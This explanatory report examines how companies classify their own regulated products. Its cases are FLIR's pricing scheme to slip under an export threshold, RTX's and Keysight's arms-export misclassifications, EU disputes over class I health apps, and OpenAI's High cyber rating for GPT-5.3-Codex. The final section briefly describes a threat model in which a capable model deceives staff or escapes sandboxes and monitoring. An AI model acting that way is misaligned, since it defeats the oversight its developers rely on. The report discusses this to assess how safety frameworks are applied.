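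BIS does not explain exactly how the money moved. Perhaps the drone maker now paid through the purchase price what it had previously paid as a share of profits. In that case neither company would have lost anything from the higher price, and FLIR could have argued that the new figure was closer to the camera's actual cost to its buyer. The words "in part" are also consistent with ordinary commercial reasons. But FLIR admitted the conduct, and it is hard to defend a price as fair market value when the parties chose it with the 25% limit in mind. Crowell & Moring warns exporters that BIS can treat any attempt to manipulate prices to get under the limit as evasion.

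A company can get under 25% legitimately. The US share would really have fallen if FLIR had replaced some of the American electronics with European ones, or if the European factory had added a costly new part. Instead, the fee changed the percentage while the camera stayed the same.

This method works best on products already close to the limit. In the invented example, a $200 fee would have been enough, because it raises the price to $4,000 and lowers the US share to exactly 25%, which the rule allows. A camera with 40% US content would need a 60% price increase, which would be much harder to explain.

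A small price increase is hard for an outsider to spot. The $300 fee adds about 8% to the price, and a buyer might pay 8% more for a longer warranty or a smaller order. A new model developed with a single partner also has few other sales to compare it with. A reviewer looking only at the XT2's final price and parts list would probably have accepted the calculation.

The best evidence would have been in the negotiations. A reviewer who compared the payment terms for the two Zenmuse models would have noticed that a fee had replaced a profit share, and could have asked why. Drafts or emails might then have shown that somebody was working towards a target percentage. A reviewer with access to FLIR's files could have objected during the negotiations, before any XT2 left Europe for China.

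BIS's single charge for the fee is also a poor measure of the scheme's scale, because BIS charged the miscalculated cameras export by export but treated the whole pricing arrangement as one violation. It did not divide the $1 million among the charges, so the penalty for the evasion alone is unknown.

With figures from many companies, analysts could look for an unusual number of products just under 25%, much as economists look for taxpayers who report incomes just below a tax threshold. BIS would first have to collect the percentages, which hardware makers don't currently report. Even then, some of the products just under the limit would be honest redesigns, and investigators would have to read the contracts to find the ones where only the price had changed.

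## RTX: military parts classified as civilian

Staff at RTX, the American defence group behind the Tomahawk missile, gave civilian ratings to military parts for years. Most of this seems to have been unplanned, unlike FLIR's hard work to obtain a civilian rating for a single sensor. In August 2024 RTX reached a settlement with the State Department covering 750 alleged violations of US arms export law, without admitting or denying them.

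### Why the boundary matters

The State Department's arms rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, cover technical data as well as military equipment. Lawyers writing on JD Supra explain that products under these rules need a licence for virtually all destinations, while EAR99 products usually need none. The State Department's policy is to refuse licences for China. A company that picks the wrong Commerce code may still end up applying for a licence, but one that treats a military part as EAR99 can send the part and its drawings almost anywhere without applying. The arms rules also count showing technical data to a foreign employee as an export, even at a plant in the United States.

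A circuit board inside a missile does not always count as military. State's list covers many parts only if they are "specially designed" for military equipment, and the definition has exceptions, which exporters call releases. The release that caused the most trouble at RTX applies, roughly, to a part with the same function and performance as one already used in a non-military product, and the same or equivalent form and fit. A board in a fighter jet can therefore count as civilian if an equivalent board is used in airliners, and someone has to make that judgement for thousands of parts.

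### How the wrong ratings arose

Many of them came from Rockwell Collins, an aircraft electronics company that sold similar products to airlines and air forces. United Technologies bought it in November 2018, renamed the business Collins Aerospace, and merged with Raytheon in 2020 to form RTX. In its charging letter, quoted at length in the trade publication WTTL's *RTX*, State blames Rockwell Collins's "general misunderstanding" of the "specially designed" definition and its releases.

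The company assumed that about 45 kinds of printed circuit board were EAR99, according to a lawyers' summary on JD Supra. Its staff sent technical data to China and bought the boards there. Thousands of them ended up in military aircraft, including B-52 bombers, F-16 fighters and the president's plane. The customers learned where the boards came from only months or years later.

Another error began with a 2015 memo about possibly selling certain radio circuit assemblies commercially. The commercial product never appeared, but staff were still relying on the memo when they sent technical data to Chinese companies as late as May 2023. The forecast in the memo may have been fair at the time, but nobody seems to have checked later whether it had come true.

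In 2018 staff misclassified data on an aluminium display housing for the F-22 fighter. In January 2023, four years after a new owner took over the business, staff sent that data to Chinese employees at a Collins site in Shanghai. Collins also sent it to four organisations in China when requesting price quotes.

The new owner also had problems with classification. Before 2017, United Technologies' written instructions for classifiers "provided no guidance on how to interpret and apply" the release for equivalent parts. Raytheon gave its engineers no specific guidance on specially designed hardware until May 2018. They also failed to apply the "see-through rule", under which a military part stays under the arms rules even when built into a larger product.

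Raytheon exported missile parts and data without authorisation to 17 countries, most of them US allies. The Aviationist's *RTX Fined $200M for Leak of F-22, F-35, B-2, E-3* (2024) dates these exports from August 2017 to August 2022, so they continued for four years after the engineers got their guidance. Most likely, the guidance improved new classifications but left old ones in place, though some of the later exports may have had other causes.

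State also wrote that trade compliance leaders at Raytheon's missile unit and at its head office knew the unit had misapplied the release and "did not take appropriate measures" to limit the damage. Letting a classification stand after learning it is wrong is a choice, unlike an engineer's honest misreading of a release.

In 2012, the State Department charged United Technologies with failing to determine which department's rules covered its products. Radical Compliance's *RTX Settles Huge Export Controls Mess* (2024) asks how the company could buy Rockwell Collins six years later without noticing the same fault. This may be partly because a buyer can check another company's classifications only by redoing them, and United Technologies' own classification staff had only recently received proper instructions.

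### How many of the 750 came from classification

RTX told investors in its *Form 8-K* (2024) that most of its disclosures resulted from jurisdiction and classification errors in "acquired and merged companies", but nobody seems to have published an exact number. Export Compliance Daily's *RTX to Pay Record $200M to Settle Alleged Defense Export Control Violations* (2024) attributes most of the violations to systemic failures at an acquired company.

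Even that figure is hard to interpret, because the available counts use different units. RTX's agreement with State lists 113 disclosures. Stephen Bryen, a former Pentagon official, wrote in an Asia Times opinion piece that only 27 disclosures since 2020 concerned Collins. Those 27 could still contain most of the 750 violations, because a single disclosure can cover dozens of exports. None of these figures is a count of wrong classification decisions, of which there may have been far fewer.

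The U.S. Department of State (2024) divided the violations into four groups, and better ratings would mainly have prevented those in the first.

| What went wrong | Example | Was a wrong rating the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff treated a military item as civilian | Circuit boards bought in China | Yes |
| Staff exported military items, some of them secret, without permission | A hard drive linked to a guided missile system, sent to Australia without proper wiping | Usually not |
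| Employees carried military data to banned destinations | Laptops taken to Iran, Lebanon and Russia | No |
| Staff broke the terms of a licence | Equipment returned late after a temporary export | No |

The laptops attracted a lot of attention, but the lawyers' summary describes only three cases involving travel. Breaking Defense's *State Department, RTX reach $200M settlement for export violations* (2024) presented the whole settlement as a case about workers who endangered secrets while travelling, and described a large number of the violations as involving travel. One employee left Lebanon off his travel request and later entered it as "Luban", which the compliance team missed through a failure of supervision.

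The true number of violations is probably higher than 750. Staff who believed a part was civilian did not keep complete records for it, and State noted that this might have left further violations undisclosed. When RTX checked its compliance with certain temporary export and import licences, it reviewed only the active ones. It told State it did not intend to review nearly 700 that had expired in the previous five years, partly because of the time and resources this would take.

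The case numbers in the agreement roughly show how slowly the problems surfaced. If the first two digits stand for the year, State opened three of the 113 cases in 2019, five in 2020, 24 in 2021, 35 in 2022, 33 in 2023 and 13 in 2024. State credits RTX's spending on compliance staff and systems with finding the violations, so cases probably rose after 2020 because RTX searched more, not because it made more mistakes.

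### What RTX agreed to do

RTX accepted a $200 million penalty under a 36-month agreement. It pays $100 million in three instalments. The State Department suspended the other $100 million on condition that RTX spends it on approved compliance work, and RTX must pay whatever remains unspent at the end. The department also decided not to bar the company from arms exports, because it had cooperated and had voluntarily disclosed every violation.

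Bryen calls the $200 million penalty meaningless for a company with revenue of about $69 billion a year, and it is roughly one day's revenue. State pressed RTX to explain why it had skipped the expired licences, so his complaint that there is no evidence the department investigated the disclosures goes too far. But State did depend on RTX to find the violations.

The agreement gave RTX 15 months, until the end of November 2025, to check which department's rules cover each military item that its arms-related divisions make, along with the technical data and services. RTX must check parts bought from suppliers before exporting them. A review like this has to include the parts that RTX considers civilian, because the misclassified ones are among them.

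RTX may leave an item out of the review if it certifies that somebody has already classified the item accurately. This could weaken the review considerably, because the staff who relied on the 2015 memo would presumably have been willing to sign such a certificate. The review therefore depends heavily on the outsider who supervises it.

For at least the first two years, the special compliance officer must be someone whom State approves and who hasn't worked for RTX in the previous five years. The officer has full access to staff, records and technical information, reports to State every six months, and can take any export problem directly to the chief executive or to State. After two years, RTX may ask to put one of its own employees in the role. An outside consultant must also audit the compliance programme within 15 months, and State can order a second audit. Because the first audit and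 the classification review have the same deadline, the auditor may have had to report before the review was complete.

Any business that RTX buys must adopt these measures within six months, unless the State Department grants an exception. If United Technologies had been under such a rule in 2018, staff would have had to look at Rockwell Collins's ratings by mid-2019.

The public may never learn how many wrong ratings the review found. State committed to publishing the agreement, the charging letter and its order, but the agreement doesn't require anyone to publish the audit report or the officer's reports, which go to State.

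### Keysight and the months of doubt

Keysight Technologies, a Californian maker of electronic test equipment, sold software that simulates many signals at once so that engineers can test radar against electronic warfare. Keysight had self-classified the software as EAR99. On 9 November 2017, the State Department's policy office told Keysight that this classification might be wrong and recommended asking for an official ruling.

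Keysight applied to the State Department for a ruling on 4 January 2018. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Lessons for Exporters from DDTC's ITAR Consent Agreement with Keysight Technologies*, it still believed its original rating was correct and went on exporting the software as EAR99. Torres Law's *Noteworthy ITAR Enforcement Actions in 2021* (2022) counts eight exports between 9 January and 18 April, to China, Russia, Japan, Israel and Canada. On 27 April the State Department ruled that the software fell under the arms rules because it was directly related to electronic warfare test sets on the military list. Keysight then stopped exporting it without a licence, disclosed its earlier exports, and appealed the ruling unsuccessfully.

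The State Department charged Keysight with 24 violations dating back to December 2015. Thirteen involved China and two involved Russia. Keysight settled in August 2021 for $6.6 million, with $2.5 million suspended for compliance spending. It also had to verify the classifications of all its products within 12 months.

Keysight and State disagreed mainly over whether the software was "directly related" to military equipment, a phrase that the arms rules use but do not define, as Miller & Chevalier point out. Keysight may well have been sincere in its interpretation. The eight exports, a third of the total, are harder to defend because Keysight made them knowing that the office responsible for the rule doubted that interpretation.

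Even so, Keysight had no clear duty to stop. On its application form, State strongly encourages companies to treat a product as military while they wait for a ruling, but doesn't require it. State once told applicants on its website that they must get approval before exporting during that time, but it withdrew the statement in 2018. Keysight's good faith still did not protect it. The law firm WSGR concludes that State will hold a company responsible for exports it made before the ruling, whatever the company believed. State also counted the eight exports as an aggravating factor. Keysight now tells customers on its support pages that it is treating some products as military while it waits for a ruling.

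### Why an old rating survives

At both companies, staff repeatedly relied on earlier classifications without rechecking them. Suppose an engineer wrongly classifies a circuit board as EAR99 in 2014, and the company's buyers send its drawings to three foreign suppliers a year. By the end of 2023, the company has committed 30 violations because of one mistake. The buyers don't classify parts themselves, and they have good reason to assume that somebody checked the code. If the company is sold, the new owner receives the wrong code with the rest of the parts database.

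No licensing officer was looking at the EAR99 shipments, so the question at Keysight was reopened only because a policy official had doubts. At RTX, it took a large internal search by companies that State had already penalised in 2012 and 2013. Auditors looking for such errors would do better to sample old ratings still in use than to concentrate on new ones. An AI developer can similarly inherit an error if it compares a new model with an older one that it underrated.

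Rechecking the ratings once may not be enough. The aerospace company Honeywell told the State Department in 2016 that it had fixed the process through which staff had sent 71 military drawings abroad without permission, most of them to China. The fixes included a mandatory second review of every international transfer through its file-sharing platform. Torres Law reports that in 2018 a Honeywell team introduced a new process for requesting price quotes. Its members either didn't review the drawings' classifications or used a method that got them wrong, and within two months they had sent out another 27 military drawings.

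## Health software in Europe declared to be lowest-risk

The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, made its own assessment of which health apps were medical devices. Nobody has done a similar check on a large batch of self-classified exports. RIVM's researchers collected 271 apps from the Google and Apple stores and three Dutch websites between November 2017 and February 2018. *Apps under the medical devices legislation* (van Drongelen, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2019) reports that they judged 56 of the apps, or 21%, to be devices and could find no CE mark on 36 of those. Another four apps carried the mark although RIVM didn't consider them devices.

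A device needs a CE mark before sale, so if RIVM was right about all 36, nearly two thirds of the devices were on the market illegally. Their makers had apparently never treated the app as a device at all, which is a more basic error than choosing too low a class. Because RIVM did not record which class the other makers had declared, its study can't show how often a class I declaration is wrong.

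The figure of 36 is probably too high. RIVM worked from public descriptions, and looked for the mark inside an app only if the app was free to download. It couldn't check 13 of the 36, because they cost money or needed a login, or because the app or its website was no longer available. If all 13 carried a mark, 23 of the 56 devices, or 41%, would still have lacked one. A few makers may also not have had European customers in mind. One app came with a disclaimer making users outside the United States responsible for compliance.

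RIVM may also have misjudged which apps were devices. Under the guidance it followed, an app is a device if it calculates a result with an algorithm, but not if it looks the result up in a digital table. RIVM often couldn't tell from the store description which method an app used.

The makers could have cleared up much of this, but few of them replied. RIVM had 40 doubtful cases, made up of the 36 unmarked devices and the four marked apps that it thought were not devices. It wrote to only 16 makers, because in the other cases it had no address, couldn't check the app, or was still unsure whether the app was a device. Three answered:

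- One was in the process of getting a CE mark, which supported RIVM's judgement.
- One had used official decision trees and consulted a lawyer before declaring its urology questionnaire a device. RIVM still disagreed.
- One objected that its heart rate monitor was not a medical device, and RIVM accepted this. The app had appeared in several places, and the only entry RIVM had kept in its database was the one that suggested a medical purpose.

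Three replies are far too few to estimate an error rate. But one of them overturned the official judgement, and the number of supposed devices might well have fallen further if the other 13 makers had replied.

### Rule 11 and the apps that moved up

RIVM also worked out the risk class of each of the 56 devices, first under the directive in force at the time and then under the Medical Device Regulation that replaced it in 2021. Under the directive, software that matched no stricter rule was class I, and a lot of software matched none. The regulation added Rule 11, which has three parts:

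- Software that provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" is class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious decline in someone's health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.
- Software that monitors bodily processes is class IIa, or class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
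- All other software is class I.

| Risk class | Apps under the old directive | Apps under the new regulation |
|---|---|---|
| I | 33 | 9 |
| IIa | 16 | 35 |
| IIb | 6 | 10 |
| III | 1 | 2 |

Of the 24 apps that left class I, 21 moved to class IIa, two to IIb and one to III, the highest class. An app that estimates the user's risk of a heart attack over the next ten years moved to IIa. An app that calculates the dose of a blood thinner moved to IIb. The app that moved to III predicts whether a patient with liver disease will die within three months, and doctors use its score to decide who gets a donor liver first. By RIVM's reading, class I was the correct class for this app under the directive, although it is hard to see the app as low-risk.

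Before the law changed, the makers of 33 of the 56 apps could approve their own product, but afterwards only nine could. The drop measures how much the law changed, not how many makers had made mistakes.

RIVM's researchers found Rule 11 difficult to apply. They noted that it could cover nearly every measuring device, since doctors often use measurements to make decisions. They put a contraception app in class III under both sets of rules, citing a special rule for contraceptives. Eight months later, official EU guidance put contraception software in class IIb. If the guidance is right, RIVM rated the app one class too high, even though it is a public institute with no stake in the outcome and used two assessors per app.

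### Guidance with almost no room for class I

The guidance came from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which consists of representatives of the EU member states. MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019) treats the first part of Rule 11 as applying to medical software in general, because such software typically provides information for medical decisions. On that reading, almost no medical software falls under the last part, "all other software". The guidance's table for converting international risk categories into European classes doesn't include class I.

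The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the rule means. The group revised the guidance in June 2025. A draft of that revision, available from the trade association Pharma Deutschland, would have made the broad reading more explicit by applying the first part of the rule even to software that only estimates someone's risk of developing a disease. The final version added an example of class I software, but the consultancy OpenRegulatory wrote afterwards that the position was still a mess.

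Companies have continued to declare their software class I. OpenRegulatory's *The MDR Class I Software Situation*, an undated page, lists 23 products on sale as class I under the new regulation, including apps for people with depression, chronic pain, anxiety disorders, alcohol addiction, breast cancer and heart failure. Nine of the 23 fall under the Hamburg authorities, which may mean that Hamburg is lenient or just that several of the makers are based there.

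OpenRegulatory compiled this list partly from a directory of German prescription apps and partly from Eudamed, the EU's device database, so it is not a count of the market. Anyone can search Eudamed for class I software registered under the new regulation. A full count there would show how many makers have declared their software class I, but somebody would still have to examine the products to find out how many declarations were correct.

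The developers who declared their software lowest-risk may have been right. The maker of a depression app could argue that the app delivers exercises, as a workbook does, and doesn't provide information that anyone uses to make a decision. That argument is weaker if the app chooses exercises based on the patient's answers, because the software is then arguably making a small treatment decision. OpenRegulatory reports hearing from one authority that depression software is at least class IIa, and from another that an app used mainly by patients is class I. It warns that these are anecdotes, but they are consistent with what is on sale.

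Specialists also disagree, sometimes within one firm. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, wrote in one article that hardly any standalone software would remain in class I, but another of its articles presents a decision tree that places some software there.

Classification matters a lot to a small company. OpenRegulatory estimates that an audit by a notified body costs a mid-five-figure sum in euros and delays a product by at least a year. Some start-ups remove features to stay in class I, which is legitimate if the features are really gone. Others give up on the market. A company that honestly rates its app class IIa may have to compete with an almost identical product whose maker chose class I and started selling immediately.

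### Skin apps that give their own verdict

A wrong class matters to patients mainly if it lets a bad product reach them. Some of the best evidence on this concerns apps that photograph a mole and estimate the risk of cancer. A 2020 systematic review by Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues in the medical journal BMJ covered nine studies of six such apps. Two of them, SkinScan and SkinVision, had CE marks, and makers could declare apps like these class I under the old directive.

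The only study of SkinScan covered 15 skin lesions, five of them melanomas, and the app missed all five. Two studies of SkinVision covered 252 lesions. The app flagged 80% of those that were cancerous or precancerous and correctly cleared 78% of the rest. Most of the studies were small and poorly designed, and the apps probably performed better than they would in ordinary use, because clinicians rather than users chose the lesions and took the pictures. The reviewers concluded that people can't rely on such apps to detect every skin cancer, and that the CE marking process did not protect the public adequately.

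Five melanomas are too few to establish how accurate SkinScan was, though its record on them was poor. Poor accuracy also does not make a class I declaration wrong. The makers may have applied the directive's rules correctly, in which case the fault lay in the rules, which let them market a cancer detector without an outside check. Rule 11 was meant to close that gap, and the 2019 guidance puts one example of melanoma image software in class III.

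### The Hamburg skin app

The best-documented dispute over a class I declaration concerns a different kind of skin app, in which a human dermatologist makes the diagnosis. The patient sends a photograph of the problem and a completed questionnaire, and the dermatologist replies with a diagnosis and sometimes a prescription. The maker, Dermanostic, had declared the app class I. A competitor, OnlineDoctor, asked the Hamburg courts to stop Dermanostic from selling it until a notified body had certified it as class IIa or higher.

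OnlineDoctor could sue because German unfair competition law treats the EU's device rules as rules of market conduct. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a maker that wrongly chooses class I gains an advantage over rivals who pay for the full assessment, so those rivals have a claim. The case went through a fast-track procedure for interim relief.

On 10 January 2024 the Regional Court of Hamburg held that the app did not have to be in class IIa or above. On 20 June 2024 the Higher Regional Court reversed that ruling (case 3 U 3/24) and barred the app from being marketed for its stated purpose until it was certified in at least class IIa.

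The dispute turned on the word "provide" in Rule 11. Dermanostic argued that its app merely passed information along without analysing it, and that this was not enough to count as providing it. CMS's *OLG Hamburg zum Inverkehrbringen medizinischer Software*, a law firm's commentary, sets out the appeal court's reasons for rejecting this argument:

- Separating "simple" from "qualified" provision of information would create uncertainty.
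- The doctor bases the diagnosis on what the app delivers, and usually has nothing else to go on.
- Software that makes diagnoses itself already falls under Rule 10, so Rule 11 must cover something more.
- The app changes its later questions according to the patient's earlier answers, so it affects what the doctor gets to see.
- The regulation aims at a high level of health protection, and a narrow reading would undermine that aim.

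The point about the questionnaire seems the strongest. If a patient picks "rash" when the real problem is a changing mole, the app may ask the wrong follow-up questions, and the doctor may never learn about the mole's history. An outside assessor could check for this. The point about Rule 10 is much weaker, because the MDCG's guidance connects that rule mainly with risks from energy passing between a device and the body, and it uses Rule 11 for software that analyses images for cancer.

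### Who supplies the diagnosis

Critics of the ruling reply that the software only carries messages between the patient, who supplies the information, and the doctor, who makes the diagnosis. A&O Shearman's *Telemedicine software under scrutiny*, another law firm's commentary, reports the objection that under the court's reading, any communication software that forwards medical information would need certification by a notified body. It also argues that courts should look at the concrete risk. Sending a photograph doesn't in itself make a misdiagnosis more likely. A dermatologist who can't see enough can ask for another picture, and certifying the software wouldn't prevent a doctor from misreading a good one.

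One example of that last problem comes from an interested party, the dermatologists' professional association, which previously had a cooperation agreement with OnlineDoctor. DocCheck, a German medical news site, quotes a circular in which the association warned its members about Dermanostic. The circular cites a consumer test in which a doctor working through the app mistook a melanoma for a harmless skin change. Even if the account is accurate, the mistake was the doctor's, and the file that a notified body reviews for a class IIa certificate would probably not have revealed it.

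The objection about communication software goes too far in one respect, because intended purpose determines whether software is a medical device. Dermanostic had stated a medical purpose, while the maker of a general messaging app doesn't intend it for diagnosis.

The app might not be a medical device at all. OpenRegulatory points out that the official guidance lists telemedicine systems among communication systems, which are not medical devices. The court barely addressed this because both companies accepted that the app was a device, and the judges in a civil case could leave an undisputed point alone. Informed people have therefore classified the same app in three ways: not a device, class I, and class IIa or higher.

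Dermanostic had a good argument that its product wasn't a medical device, but CMS suspects it wanted that status for reimbursement by public health insurers and for tenders. Both companies had bid for a contract with Techniker Krankenkasse, a large German insurer. Class I would have suited a company with those aims, since it offered the status of a medical device without the expense of an outside assessment. This doesn't show that Dermanostic read the rule in bad faith. A court of first instance accepted its rating, which makes its reading hard to call unreasonable.

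### Competitors as inspectors

OnlineDoctor had less to lose from a strict reading than Dermanostic did. According to DocCheck, OnlineDoctor had put its software on the market in 2021 as class I under the old directive. Transitional rules, which Dermanostic could not use, let OnlineDoctor keep selling it while applying for class IIa certification, which it expected around 2025. The DocCheck article suggests that OnlineDoctor used device law against an unwelcome competitor, but acknowledges that this is a guess.

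If DocCheck's account is right, two similar apps were available to patients at the time of the ruling, neither had been through a class IIa assessment, and the court removed only one. That looks unfair to Dermanostic, but neither this nor OnlineDoctor's motive affects whether Dermanostic's rating was correct.

A competitor is well placed to check ratings because it understands the product, notices when a similar one appears with a lower class, and pays its own lawyers. The American company that told the State Department about its rival's explosive detectors was in much the same position. German law goes further by letting the competitor go straight to court without waiting for an overstretched regulator. CMS describes this as a powerful remedy that is unusual internationally.

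However, competitors sue for commercial reasons. If every company in a market has chosen the same convenient class, none has a reason to complain, and a dangerous product with no close rival may never be challenged. The company that sues also chooses what to argue. OnlineDoctor was seeking certification for its own app, so it had no wish to claim that such apps aren't devices, and the court never properly examined what may be the best objection to its ruling.

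The ruling didn't take Dermanostic offline either. One of its founders wrote on LinkedIn that the service was continuing as normal, and DocCheck reports that the app remained available as a self-certified class I product for "improving patient management". The court's ban covered the app with a stated purpose that included examining skin changes, so a new statement of purpose may have been enough to avoid the ban. It is unclear whether Dermanostic also changed the software. If it didn't, this is an example of a maker changing the basis of a rating without changing the product.

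No later ruling in the dispute seems to have been reported by late 2026. The judgment is still a regional court's interim decision about one app, and CMS expects Rule 11 to remain open to considerable argument. There is no sign that the judgment led to widespread removal of class I software in Hamburg or elsewhere.

### Rewriting the rule

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Rule 11. According to the professional association RAPS, a Commission official said the aim was to match the class to the clinical risk and avoid raising it where software has little effect on patients. The new text makes class I the default, with exceptions that depend on how serious the patient's situation is and what the software contributes.

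Experts read this proposal in opposite ways. The consultancy deGRANDSON wrote that the vast majority of medical software would move to class I and that makers would no longer need a notified body. *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), by COCIR, a trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, concludes that class I appears impossible under the same text.

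COCIR seems to be right. The exceptions cover software intended for a disease or condition "in a critical situation", "in a serious situation" or "in a non-serious situation", the last of which is class IIa. Every situation is critical, serious or non-serious, so one of the exceptions applies to any software intended for a disease or condition, and none of it falls into the default class I.

This may be a drafting accident. The Commission was trying to turn an international risk table into legal prose, which its official conceded is very hard. GAIA's *Urgent technical adjustment to MDR Annex VIII, Rule 11* (2026), a letter from a Hamburg maker of health software to the German health ministry, includes a table of the results. It proposes limiting several of the exceptions to software that actually treats or diagnoses, which would allow three of the nine combinations into class I.

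| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa (GAIA's version: I) |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa (GAIA's version: I) | IIa (GAIA's version: I) |

Software "drives" care if its output guides the next test or treatment, and "informs" care if it only sets out options or background. COCIR objects that these definitions overlap and that makers choose the wording of their own intended purpose. Under a repaired rule, the maker of an app for a serious illness could put the same software in class I by writing "informs" instead of "drives". The distinction matters less under the current rule, because both kinds of software usually need review by a notified body.

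COCIR would prefer a test of whether a health professional reviews the software's output before anyone acts on it. Software for non-serious conditions would always be class I, and professional oversight would lower the class to IIa in critical and serious situations. The oversight test is easier to check, because an inspector can ask who reviews the output and whether that person can overrule it, although a doctor who approves 200 results an hour would presumably pass on paper. COCIR's members and GAIA both stand to benefit from a larger class I, so their alternatives deserve more caution than their criticisms.

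The proposal could also reopen the question in the Hamburg case. The current rule covers software that "provides" information, and the appeal court held that an app can provide information without generating any. The Commission's text instead covers software intended to "generate an output". A company that only forwards photographs could argue that its app generates nothing and so falls outside Rule 11, which would probably put it back in class I. The court's reading of "provide" would no longer settle the matter, although Dermanostic's adaptive questionnaire would make the company's argument harder.

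Parliament's public health committee has approved the Commission's proposal largely unchanged, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), from the Spanish health news site Redacción Médica, reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote in December. Makers must classify their software under the old Rule 11 until Parliament and the member states agree on a final text.

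## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and California's frontier AI law

In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex and rated it High for cybersecurity, although it wasn't sure the model deserved such a strict rating. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, then accused the company of breaking California law. It argued that OpenAI had not met a requirement in its own safety framework for models with that rating. The group did not dispute the rating itself.

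OpenAI both wrote the rule in this dispute and decided what it meant, whereas European makers of health software argue about a rule that legislators wrote.

### How OpenAI turns test scores into a rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Before a release, staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They are supposed to use the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses, because an attacker might find a way around refusals.

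The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies. Test scores alone don't settle the question, because the group makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

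For cybersecurity, the two ratings work roughly as follows.

| Rating | Ability | What OpenAI commits to |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and use of serious software flaws | Tighter security, safeguards against misuse before outside release, safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, and help for cyberdefence |
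| Critical | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |

Misalignment here means the model itself works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or evading monitoring. The February dispute was about the safeguards against misalignment.

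### What California requires

Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the law requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, and bans misleading statements about compliance. The framework must address catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

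The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The law excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its framework.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law's minimum requirement is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it, and change it when necessary.

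### A High rating on uncertain evidence

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three cybersecurity tests. The first consists of professional-level hacking puzzles. The second, CVE-Bench, measures how consistently a model can exploit flaws in real web applications. In the third, the Cyber Range, the model must carry out multi-step attacks in a simulated network. OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because real targets have defenders and are much messier. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

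The biggest change was in the Cyber Range, where the new model solved 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. The CVE-Bench score rose only from 87% to 90%, and the puzzle results didn't improve. The security company Irregular also tested a near-final version, which solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. It scored 72% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, slightly below its predecessor's 75%.

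OpenAI could have defended a lower rating on these results. It wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold, but treated the model as High because it couldn't rule this out. An exporter would be showing similar caution if it applied for a licence because it wasn't sure that its laser was EAR99.

The rating also led OpenAI to monitor conversations for signs of hacking, send some high-risk requests to a less capable model, and ask heavy users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity. These measures targeted people who might misuse the model.

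### Two readings of one clause

The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI was also required to have safeguards against a misaligned model and didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that this requirement applies only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card.

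Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those in a cyberattack, without human direction. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's table, in the column on risks, where OpenAI warns that a model with both abilities might get around its sandboxes and monitoring. The neighbouring column lists the safeguards, and its only condition on the misalignment duty is "for large-scale internal deployment".

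On a plain reading of the table, a High rating triggers everything in the safeguards column, so the Midas Project is right. A second table gives this reading some support, because its entry for long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is High or Critical "in any of the Tracked Categories". But the table presents this as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could again argue that it applies only to models with that capability.

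OpenAI's reading makes more sense given the purpose of the safeguards. The framework calls them "risk-specific" and tells staff to work out how harm could occur before choosing a safeguard for each route. If a model can't act alone for long, one route to harm may be closed. An appendix lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with the misalignment risk.

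That appendix helps OpenAI less than it seems to, because under it OpenAI has to show that the model lacks autonomy. The suggested evidence is a set of evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way the threat model describes. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy on proxy tests and that internal experts agreed. The company also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. For a model near the threshold, it matters a great deal whether the duty applies until OpenAI shows that the model lacks autonomy or only after somebody shows that the model is autonomous.

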